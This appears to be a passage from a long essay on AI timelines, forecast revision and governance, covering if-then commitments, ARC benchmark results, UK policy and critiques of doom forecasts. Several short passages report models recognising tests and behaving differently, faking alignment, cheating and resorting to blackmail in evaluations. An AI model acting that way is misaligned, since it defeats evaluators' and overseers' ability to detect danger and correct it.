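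The payoffs also depend on the assumption that keeping China behind makes the world safer. That might be true if the leading country uses its lead to be careful. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first, controls help only if they slow the whole world down or make a treaty easier to enforce. A separate Chinese chip industry would probably make enforcement harder, since inspectors could no longer track most chips through a few suppliers outside China.

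### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Karnofsky helped develop a policy for people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". If the protections aren't ready, the model's release or development must be delayed.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model whose advice could give someone a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting such advice. The developer must also store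 the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that can't do both shouldn't release the model, or even keep it.

People with very different timelines can sign the same text without settling their disagreement, because they expect different things to follow from it. Someone who thinks the capability is imminent expects strong protections soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little more than regular testing. Suppose testing costs 1 unit a year and the protections cost 20 units once a model crosses the tripwire. If Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance of a crossing within four years, she expects a total cost of 14 units over that period, while Tomas, who puts the chance at 2%, expects 4.4. If Tomas is right, the policy will probably cost only the 4 units spent on testing.

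The agreement depends on noticing the capability in time. A conclusive test would give novices an AI adviser and see whether they can build and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers therefore use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well doesn't show that a model is close. Testers can also miss an ability that appears only with better prompts, tools or further training. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making the protections compulsory when a model seems to be nearing the tripwire.

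Faster progress leaves a company less time to prepare between its warning level and the tripwire. Suppose a company needs three months to test a model and a year to improve its security, and sets its warning level 18 months of progress before the tripwire, which leaves three months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, which is roughly what METR estimated had happened at Anthropic by October, the 18 months shrink to nine and the security improvements finish six months late. The commitment then requires the company to stop and wait when waiting hurts it most. Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He suggests that early commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor is close to overtaking, so they would constrain companies least in a close race.

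He warned in 2024 that the system might not be ready if extremely dangerous capabilities appeared within a few years. In his example timetable, companies would experiment for a year or two before formal standards and regulation took over. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary. It also found that reliable testing had become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could cross a tripwire without anyone noticing.

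Some critics think the triggers have already failed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have demanded a pause if AI showed apparently deceptive behaviour or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and companies have not paused. Nobody made that commitment in 2020, and it is easy to write one in hindsight that today's models would break. Still, a threshold that once sounded alarming can seem ordinary by the time a model reaches it, which is a good reason to write the exact test and response into law beforehand.

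*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would extend triggers to whole countries, which would pause when AI reaches agreed red lines. A critic quoted in *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem* asks whether this means racing to the brink and hoping we can stop. That objection is decisive for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the first model to cross a red line might kill everyone. Karnofsky concedes that the framework probably can't be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. Triggers are easiest to defend for someone who thinks the danger is real but that tests will reveal it before it causes harm.

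### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the assessment, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they find it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

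*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong measures can get weaker as evidence comes in. Closing borders, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when governments know least about it, and may no longer work by the time they know more. The comparison supports acting early against a danger that spreads or compounds. It is less helpful in choosing what to do, because officials know how diseases spread, whereas a rule written for today's language models could miss the systems that turn out to be dangerous.

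Governments can reduce the dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites global warming and the ozone hole, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led people to look for it. A duty to report incidents or allow outside testing would work similarly. It would do little harm if Tomas is right, and if Ruth's forecast is right, it could give governments a warning they would otherwise miss.

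### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want resilience to be central to how societies manage AI risk. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, a society can't rely on every model being aligned or on keeping models away from criminals, so it needs to be able to withstand attacks and recover from them.

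Kapoor and colleagues put the heads of many AI companies in the same camp as some of the industry's strongest critics. In their view, both groups believe that superintelligence would sweep aside every institution in its way, so the critics concentrate on slowing AI down. People at the opposite extreme treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they want governments to ask how to make trials faster.

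This position doesn't depend on transformative AI being near or extinction being likely. Better protection for hospital computers would help in the first ordinary cyberattack, so Tomas could support it even if he gave up his 10%. The position does depend on a forecast of how long a capable system, once built, would take to affect the world. If AI passes Ruth's milestone in 2028 but takes ten years to change most workplaces and governments, institutional reforms that begin now could be ready in time. If AI could seize power within months of passing it, only the quickest measures would be ready.

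The evidence on that delay is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on messier ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can speed up research a lot despite that gap. Neither result shows how fast a court or a health service will change.

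Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what kind of thing AI is, and it would remain even if they agreed on when powerful AI will arrive. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the habit of treating it as a separate species. Institutions have many opportunities to manage AI if it is a tool that people adopt, but resilience gives little protection if it is an agent that can outwit everyone.

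### The reasons governments give

In late November 2026, the British government adopted parts of several of these arguments. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's warning that the world is "approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. This is a short-timelines argument, though it gives no date. Burnham wants urgent international agreement because he believes the tipping point is close, and he told a parliamentary committee that countries would need to make the decisive choices in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

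The advice behind the speech is more cautious. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) publishes a transcript of the committee hearing, where Burnham read part of a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute's leaders believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They are also highly uncertain how far AI will speed up its own development. Their reasoning is much closer to the expected-value argument because it considers what could happen and how serious it would be, though they give no probability and no estimate of the stakes.

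The letter also contains something close to a premise of the timing-independent argument. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes its statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with both points and conclude that nobody should build such systems. Burnham concludes that humans must stay in control, and proposes four principles:

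- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a moratorium. The first principle could amount to one if developers had to prove they could control a system before building it, but Burnham didn't propose that.

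Britain's funded measures are justified mostly by harm that is already happening. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had probably helped the attackers who hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The government has put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Its cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Much of this is the kind of resilience Kapoor and colleagues favour, and ministers could support it without having considered superintelligence.

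International policy depends much more on timing. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher that same year. If it is right, governments could still be negotiating over human control when companies start to rely on AI alone for their research.

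## What happens when forecasts change or fail

If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, critics will call the AI Futures Project's forecast a failure, and the group will probably publish a later date. Whether that revision is honest depends on what the group already believed about the years after 2027, and a single date doesn't show this.

### When the date passes

Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's division of it by presidential term shows how an honest forecaster should respond if such AI has not arrived by a given date. If it does not exist by January 2029, the 28% for the current term is ruled out and 72% remains. Dividing each later figure by 0.72 gives the third column below. The fourth column repeats the step for January 2033.

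| Arrival | Forecast in early 2026 | If nothing by January 2029 | If nothing by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | 33% | 65% |
| Median | 2030 | About the start of 2033 | About 2042 |
| Wait until the median | 4 years | 4 years | 9 years |

In January 2029, Kokotajlo could say that his median was four years away, as he did in 2026, without having changed his mind. He gave a 72% chance in advance that he would be in this position, though many people would take it for evasion. By January 2033, the same forecast implies a wait of about nine years, if the probability he gave to 2037–2051 is spread evenly, so he would need new evidence to still say four.

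A missed date should also change how much people trust the forecaster. Suppose a listener trusts Kokotajlo and Ord equally and treats their milestones as the same. Kokotajlo gave about a 72% chance that nothing would arrive by early 2029, and Ord gave about 90%. If nothing does, the listener's trust in Kokotajlo should fall only from 50% to 44%, which is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.90). A miss would count much more against Amodei's claim that a "country" of brilliant AIs will almost certainly exist by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, and Ord gives an 80% chance that nothing arrives by then, trust in Amodei should fall from 50% to 6%. A year without major advances would also count more against the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which gives a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028, than against Kokotajlo's earlier one.

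When a forecast date for AGI passes, people may not agree on whether AGI has arrived. In his Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below, but once the mist thickens around them they can't say exactly when they entered it. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the best AI of the time already counted as AGI.

Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030. Ruth then gives it a 40% chance of arriving in the next six years, so she can no longer say it will probably arrive within a few years, and her short-timelines argument for hurrying fails. But she still gives it a 70% chance of arriving by 2046, and the expected-value argument barely changes. If the country's programme still costs $100 billion and removes 5% of the risk, its benefit falls from 42 to 35 times its cost on Ruth's forecast, and from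 5 to 4.1 times on Tomas's.

### JWS, Steven Byrnes and the approaching aliens

A forecast can also fail because the technology behind it stops improving. In June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed François Chollet, an AI researcher who thought language models would never become generally intelligent just by getting bigger. Chollet's main evidence was ARC, a set of puzzles he had designed. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a hidden rule that turns one grid into another, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. People recruited online scored about 85%, while the best AI system scored 34% on the puzzles Chollet kept secret. He argued that the models had memorised a huge number of patterns, whereas intelligence is the ability to master an unfamiliar task from very little data.

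JWS (2024) argued in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that if Chollet was right, the next step towards AGI would need ideas that nobody had yet. Safety researchers would then know very little about the systems they were trying to make safe. JWS concluded that "cluelessness would overcome our ability to steer the future" and that AI safety would no longer be overwhelmingly valuable.

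Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also expected language models to plateau, disagreed in the comments. He compared AGI to extremely capable aliens who will almost certainly come to Earth, though nobody knows when or what they will be like. For decades hardly anyone prepares. Then a scientist, Dr. S, points to some dots in the sky, which represent language models, and announces that they are the aliens, five to ten years away. Society suddenly takes an interest, but the dots turn out to be small meteors. Byrnes argued that Dr. S's mistake is no reason to stop preparing, because it only puts everyone back where they were before the announcement.

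He also listed work that would be useful after a plateau. Researchers could study how to make AI safe if it learned the way the human brain does, since they already know something about how the brain learns. They could explain to the public why human extinction is possible, or help governments and companies build institutions for cooperating on safety. A plateau in language models wouldn't necessarily mean a long wait for AGI, which Chollet himself expected between about 2038 and 2048.

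JWS rejected the start of the allegory, arguing that nobody knows the aliens are coming and that there are no signs of them in the sky. JWS had looked through the telescope and seen meteors, and would be upset if people still wanted money for a giant anti-alien laser instead of bednets against malaria. Another reader asked whether this meant the chance of AGI within 50 years was below 10%. JWS replied that the uncertainty was too deep for a number to mean much, and that without urgency, calling AI the most pressing problem required "further controversial philosophical assumptions".

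Byrnes is right that a mistaken sighting doesn't change the earlier evidence. But his allegory is persuasive mostly because it starts with a chance of well over 90% that the aliens are coming. It would be much less persuasive with Tomas's 10%. JWS is right that a plateau makes some work less useful, but JWS's argument depends on a plateau making nearly all the work useless, and Byrnes's list is a good answer to that.

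The value of the country's programme depends heavily on philosophical assumptions. If it protects everyone alive, it costs about $2,900 per life saved on Ruth's forecast. If she learned that a plateau had ruled out arrival by 2030, but still saw a 70% chance of arrival by 2046, the cost would rise to about $3,600, still less than the $5,000 it takes to save a life through charity. If the programme were also half as effective because it was unclear what to prepare for, the cost would be $7,100, and JWS's bednets would be the better choice. But for someone who counts 100 trillion future people, halving the effect would barely weaken the case for the programme. So Byrnes's conclusion that the work stays overwhelmingly valuable requires either a high chance of catastrophe or a large weight on future generations.

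### What models have done on ARC since

The plateau didn't happen. In December 2024, six months after the exchange, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's o3 model. It then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on this version in the 2025 competition, which drew 1,455 teams, was 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

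In 2024 JWS wrote "I'd definitely change my opinions" if anyone beat ARC under the competition's restrictions, though the direction would depend on how they did it. The 2026 winners met this condition on harder puzzles, with systems that run offline.

It is less clear how they did it. The same question came up in 2024, when Greenblatt got a language model to solve about half of the public puzzles by having it write many candidate programs for each one. JWS thought the intelligence had come from Greenblatt, who designed the prompts and the surrounding code. A reader replied that, if so, a much weaker model should do just as well. Greenblatt expected that it wouldn't, because older models could hardly write code.

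*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the new systems, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It uses an open language model whose agents write programs, test them and revise the answers. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. This gives some support to Chollet's earlier claim that progress would require combining language models with search through possible programs. It gives much less support to JWS's argument, because the system is still built around a language model and researchers can study it with existing methods.

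ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a better test of learning something new. It puts an AI into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. JWS had doubted that a model could really learn while in use, because its internal numbers stay fixed after training. Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents form hypotheses about the rules, try a few moves and write down what they discover.

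The best commercial models need less help, but their scores depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using standard software that lets a model keep notes. With an adapter for OpenAI's own system it reached 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved all six levels when OpenAI let it retain its previous reasoning and compress its history. A low score can therefore be poor evidence of a plateau, because it may reflect the test software more than the model.

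JWS also expected language models to remain tools for researchers and not to speed up AI development dramatically. METR's findings at Anthropic are strong evidence against that too. Byrnes was also wrong about the plateau, but his case for safety work didn't depend on that forecast.

### Can anyone test the expected-value argument?

An argument that holds whether or not AI progress plateaus can look as though no evidence could count against it. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs accuses people who warn of superintelligence of arguing this way. When they miss a date, "they just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct". The example given is the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. The team's forecasts had moved later since the scenario was published, though they moved earlier again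 in 2026. Moving a date is legitimate if the new one follows from a published distribution or from evidence that anyone can check, and the AI Futures Project publishes both.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, makes a stronger version of the charge. It calls Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science" because their theory makes predictions about future superintelligence but none that anyone can test on earlier systems. If an AI behaves well, they can always say it is hiding its real goals. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

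In a point-by-point reply, S.K. answers that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. This reasonably explains why good behaviour today is weak evidence of safety. But Yudkowsky and Soares also cite models that cheated or resorted to blackmail in tests as evidence for their theory. If they discount the good behaviour of weak models, they should also discount much of the bad behaviour.

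Their theory implies that disaster is very likely. The expected-value argument doesn't, which makes it harder to test. Tomas, for example, forecasts a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years. Twenty years without one would be only 1.01 times as likely if the risk were zero as if it were 1%, so he would learn almost nothing from reaching 2046 safely. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with John Graunt's 1662 figures for child deaths in London, which anyone could check against the parish records he used.

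Evidence can still raise or lower the numbers that go into the calculation.

| Input | What would lower it |
|---|---|
| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Several years in which AI gets no better at long tasks, or stops speeding up research, despite heavy investment |
| Chance that it causes a catastrophe | Models that have real opportunities to escape control and repeatedly don't take them |
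| Share of the risk that work removes | Safety methods that keep failing on the next generation of models, or companies fixing the problems anyway |
| Value at stake | Mostly ethical arguments, or evidence that other dangers would soon end humanity |

How far the estimates would have to fall depends on whose lives count. The country's programme breaks even at a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. If Tomas still thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, he should withdraw his support once his estimate of the chance that it would kill everyone falls from 10% to below 2%. That would take evidence about 5.4 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of passing some test, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance because it might fake good behaviour. Three independent passes would be enough, since (0.9 ÷ 0.5)³ = 5.8. If a dangerous model can recognise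 every test, however, the passes aren't independent, and three might be hardly stronger evidence than one.

If the calculation includes 100 trillion future people, the programme breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 2 in a billion. Tomas would then need evidence more than 5 million times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not, and no realistic set of tests could supply that. So the charge is largely right about the version that counts everyone who might ever live and multiplies without limit, but mostly wrong about the version that counts people alive today.

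### Crying wolf

Some critics distrust the forecasters' motives as well as their methods. In a 2019 essay, *The AI Timelines Scam*, the researcher Jessica Taylor argued that pressures such as the benefit companies get from hype were pushing people towards short timelines, whether or not they knew it. Taylor also criticised the practice of keeping the reasons for a forecast private on safety grounds, which leaves outsiders unable to check them.

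One reader replied that someone could write an equally convincing essay about a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Others pointed out that many leading AI researchers were publicly saying at the time that AGI was far away, partly because they feared losing funding when the hype collapsed. One reader suggested a compromise on secrecy, in which people could publish their probabilities and any reasons that were safe to share, and say how much their view depended on the reasons they withheld.

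Six years later, a reader who had sympathised with Taylor returned to the discussion to say they had badly underestimated AI's practical impact, and that the boosters of 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been right about the direction. Taylor's point about incentives is a good reason to give less weight to a company's claims, but it doesn't show whether those claims are true. Someone who treated hype as evidence of slow progress would have been wrong.

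Repeated false alarms can make people stop listening even when every warning was reasonable. If experts give three warnings, each correctly putting the chance of a danger appearing at 20%, there is still a 51% chance that all three come to nothing. *Consider chilling out in 2028* describes parents who were told when young that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilization, and who doubted later warnings as a result. The post proposes that people alarmed about AI pause and reconsider in 2028 if the world still looks much the same. Fixing the date in advance makes it harder to ignore a failed prediction, but the right response depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, for example, made a quiet start to 2028 the most likely outcome.

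Ord expects some of this trouble in 2027. A huge number of people heard about *AI 2027*, and many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction, although its authors meant it to illustrate how things might go. By the time they wrote it, 2027 was no longer even Kokotajlo's median. Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He advises those who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to say things that will later make their position look discredited.

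That advice has a downside if AI does come early. Suppose that naming a date doubles a campaigner's influence if AI arrives by then, and halves it if AI arrives later. Naming the date is then worthwhile only if early arrival is more than half as likely as late arrival. It would be worthwhile for Ruth, who gives 50% to arrival by the end of 2030 and 35% to 2031–2046, but not for Tomas, who gives them 2% and 8%. Ruth could lose less influence if the date passes by stating her 50% along with it, though many listeners will remember only the date.

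The public mood can change before a forecast's date has passed. MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, a collection of articles from late 2025, responded to growing doubts about AI and rumours of a financial bubble. One article, *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, considered whether setbacks such as the disappointing release of GPT-5 had weakened the case of those who warn about advanced AI. The people interviewed were still worried. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Kokotajlo, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a critic of the effective altruism community hoped that a crash would prompt soul-searching among its members, as the collapse of FTX had.

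The events of 2026 went against the doubters. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic in November, and the ARC results followed in December. A single disappointing product had been weak evidence about the trend, and a stock-market crash would be too, because investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving, as many did with the internet. A crash would matter more if it left companies unable to afford the computing power that progress depends on.

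### Are debates about timelines worth having?

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that people concerned about AI were spending too much time trying to predict when AGI will arrive. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* argues that earlier surveys and reports had already shown the most important thing, that AGI this century is a serious possibility. Slightly better evidence of the same kind would probably not persuade people who still doubted this. Brundage also worried, though less, that speculating about dates could damage the community's reputation.

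His better arguments are about how little an accurate forecast would usually help. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system as it appeared, and many of the risks were impossible to foresee. He also thought most of the useful work, such as assessing risks, starting serious regulation and getting capable people into government, would be the same for any plausible date. He made exceptions only for extremes, such as one year versus a hundred.

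Brundage said he would reconsider if someone showed him realistic cases in which a moderate difference in timelines led to a very different policy. Ord's example of chip export controls is one, since they could help if AI arrives in 2028 but backfire if it arrives in 2035. A few years' difference can also determine whether a two-year degree is a good choice, and Cook and Corlouer's best rate of spending on a hard problem falls from 35% to 8% a year when the median timeline lengthens from eight years to eighteen.

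Even so, the value of a better forecast is limited. In Ruth's original comparison, testing is her best project, at 6.3 units. If she knew which period AI would arrive in, she could choose testing if AI was coming by 2030 and training researchers otherwise, which would be worth (0.50 × 10) + (0.20 × 8) + (0.15 × 12) = 8.4 units on average. Perfect knowledge would therefore make her a third more effective, and Tomas about a quarter more effective.

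Real forecasting research provides only a small part of that. But if it provided a tenth, and everyone in a field of 1,500 people acted on it, the benefit would equal the work of roughly 35 to 50 more people. That could easily justify a few small forecasting groups, but not having all 1,500 people spend a tenth of their time arguing about dates, which would take the work of 150 people.

Many of those arguments also couldn't change what anyone does. If Ruth adjusts her later probabilities in proportion, testing remains her best project as long as she gives transformative AI more than about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. She therefore has a practical reason to listen to somebody who thinks the chance is 20%, but not to debate whether it is 40% or 60%.
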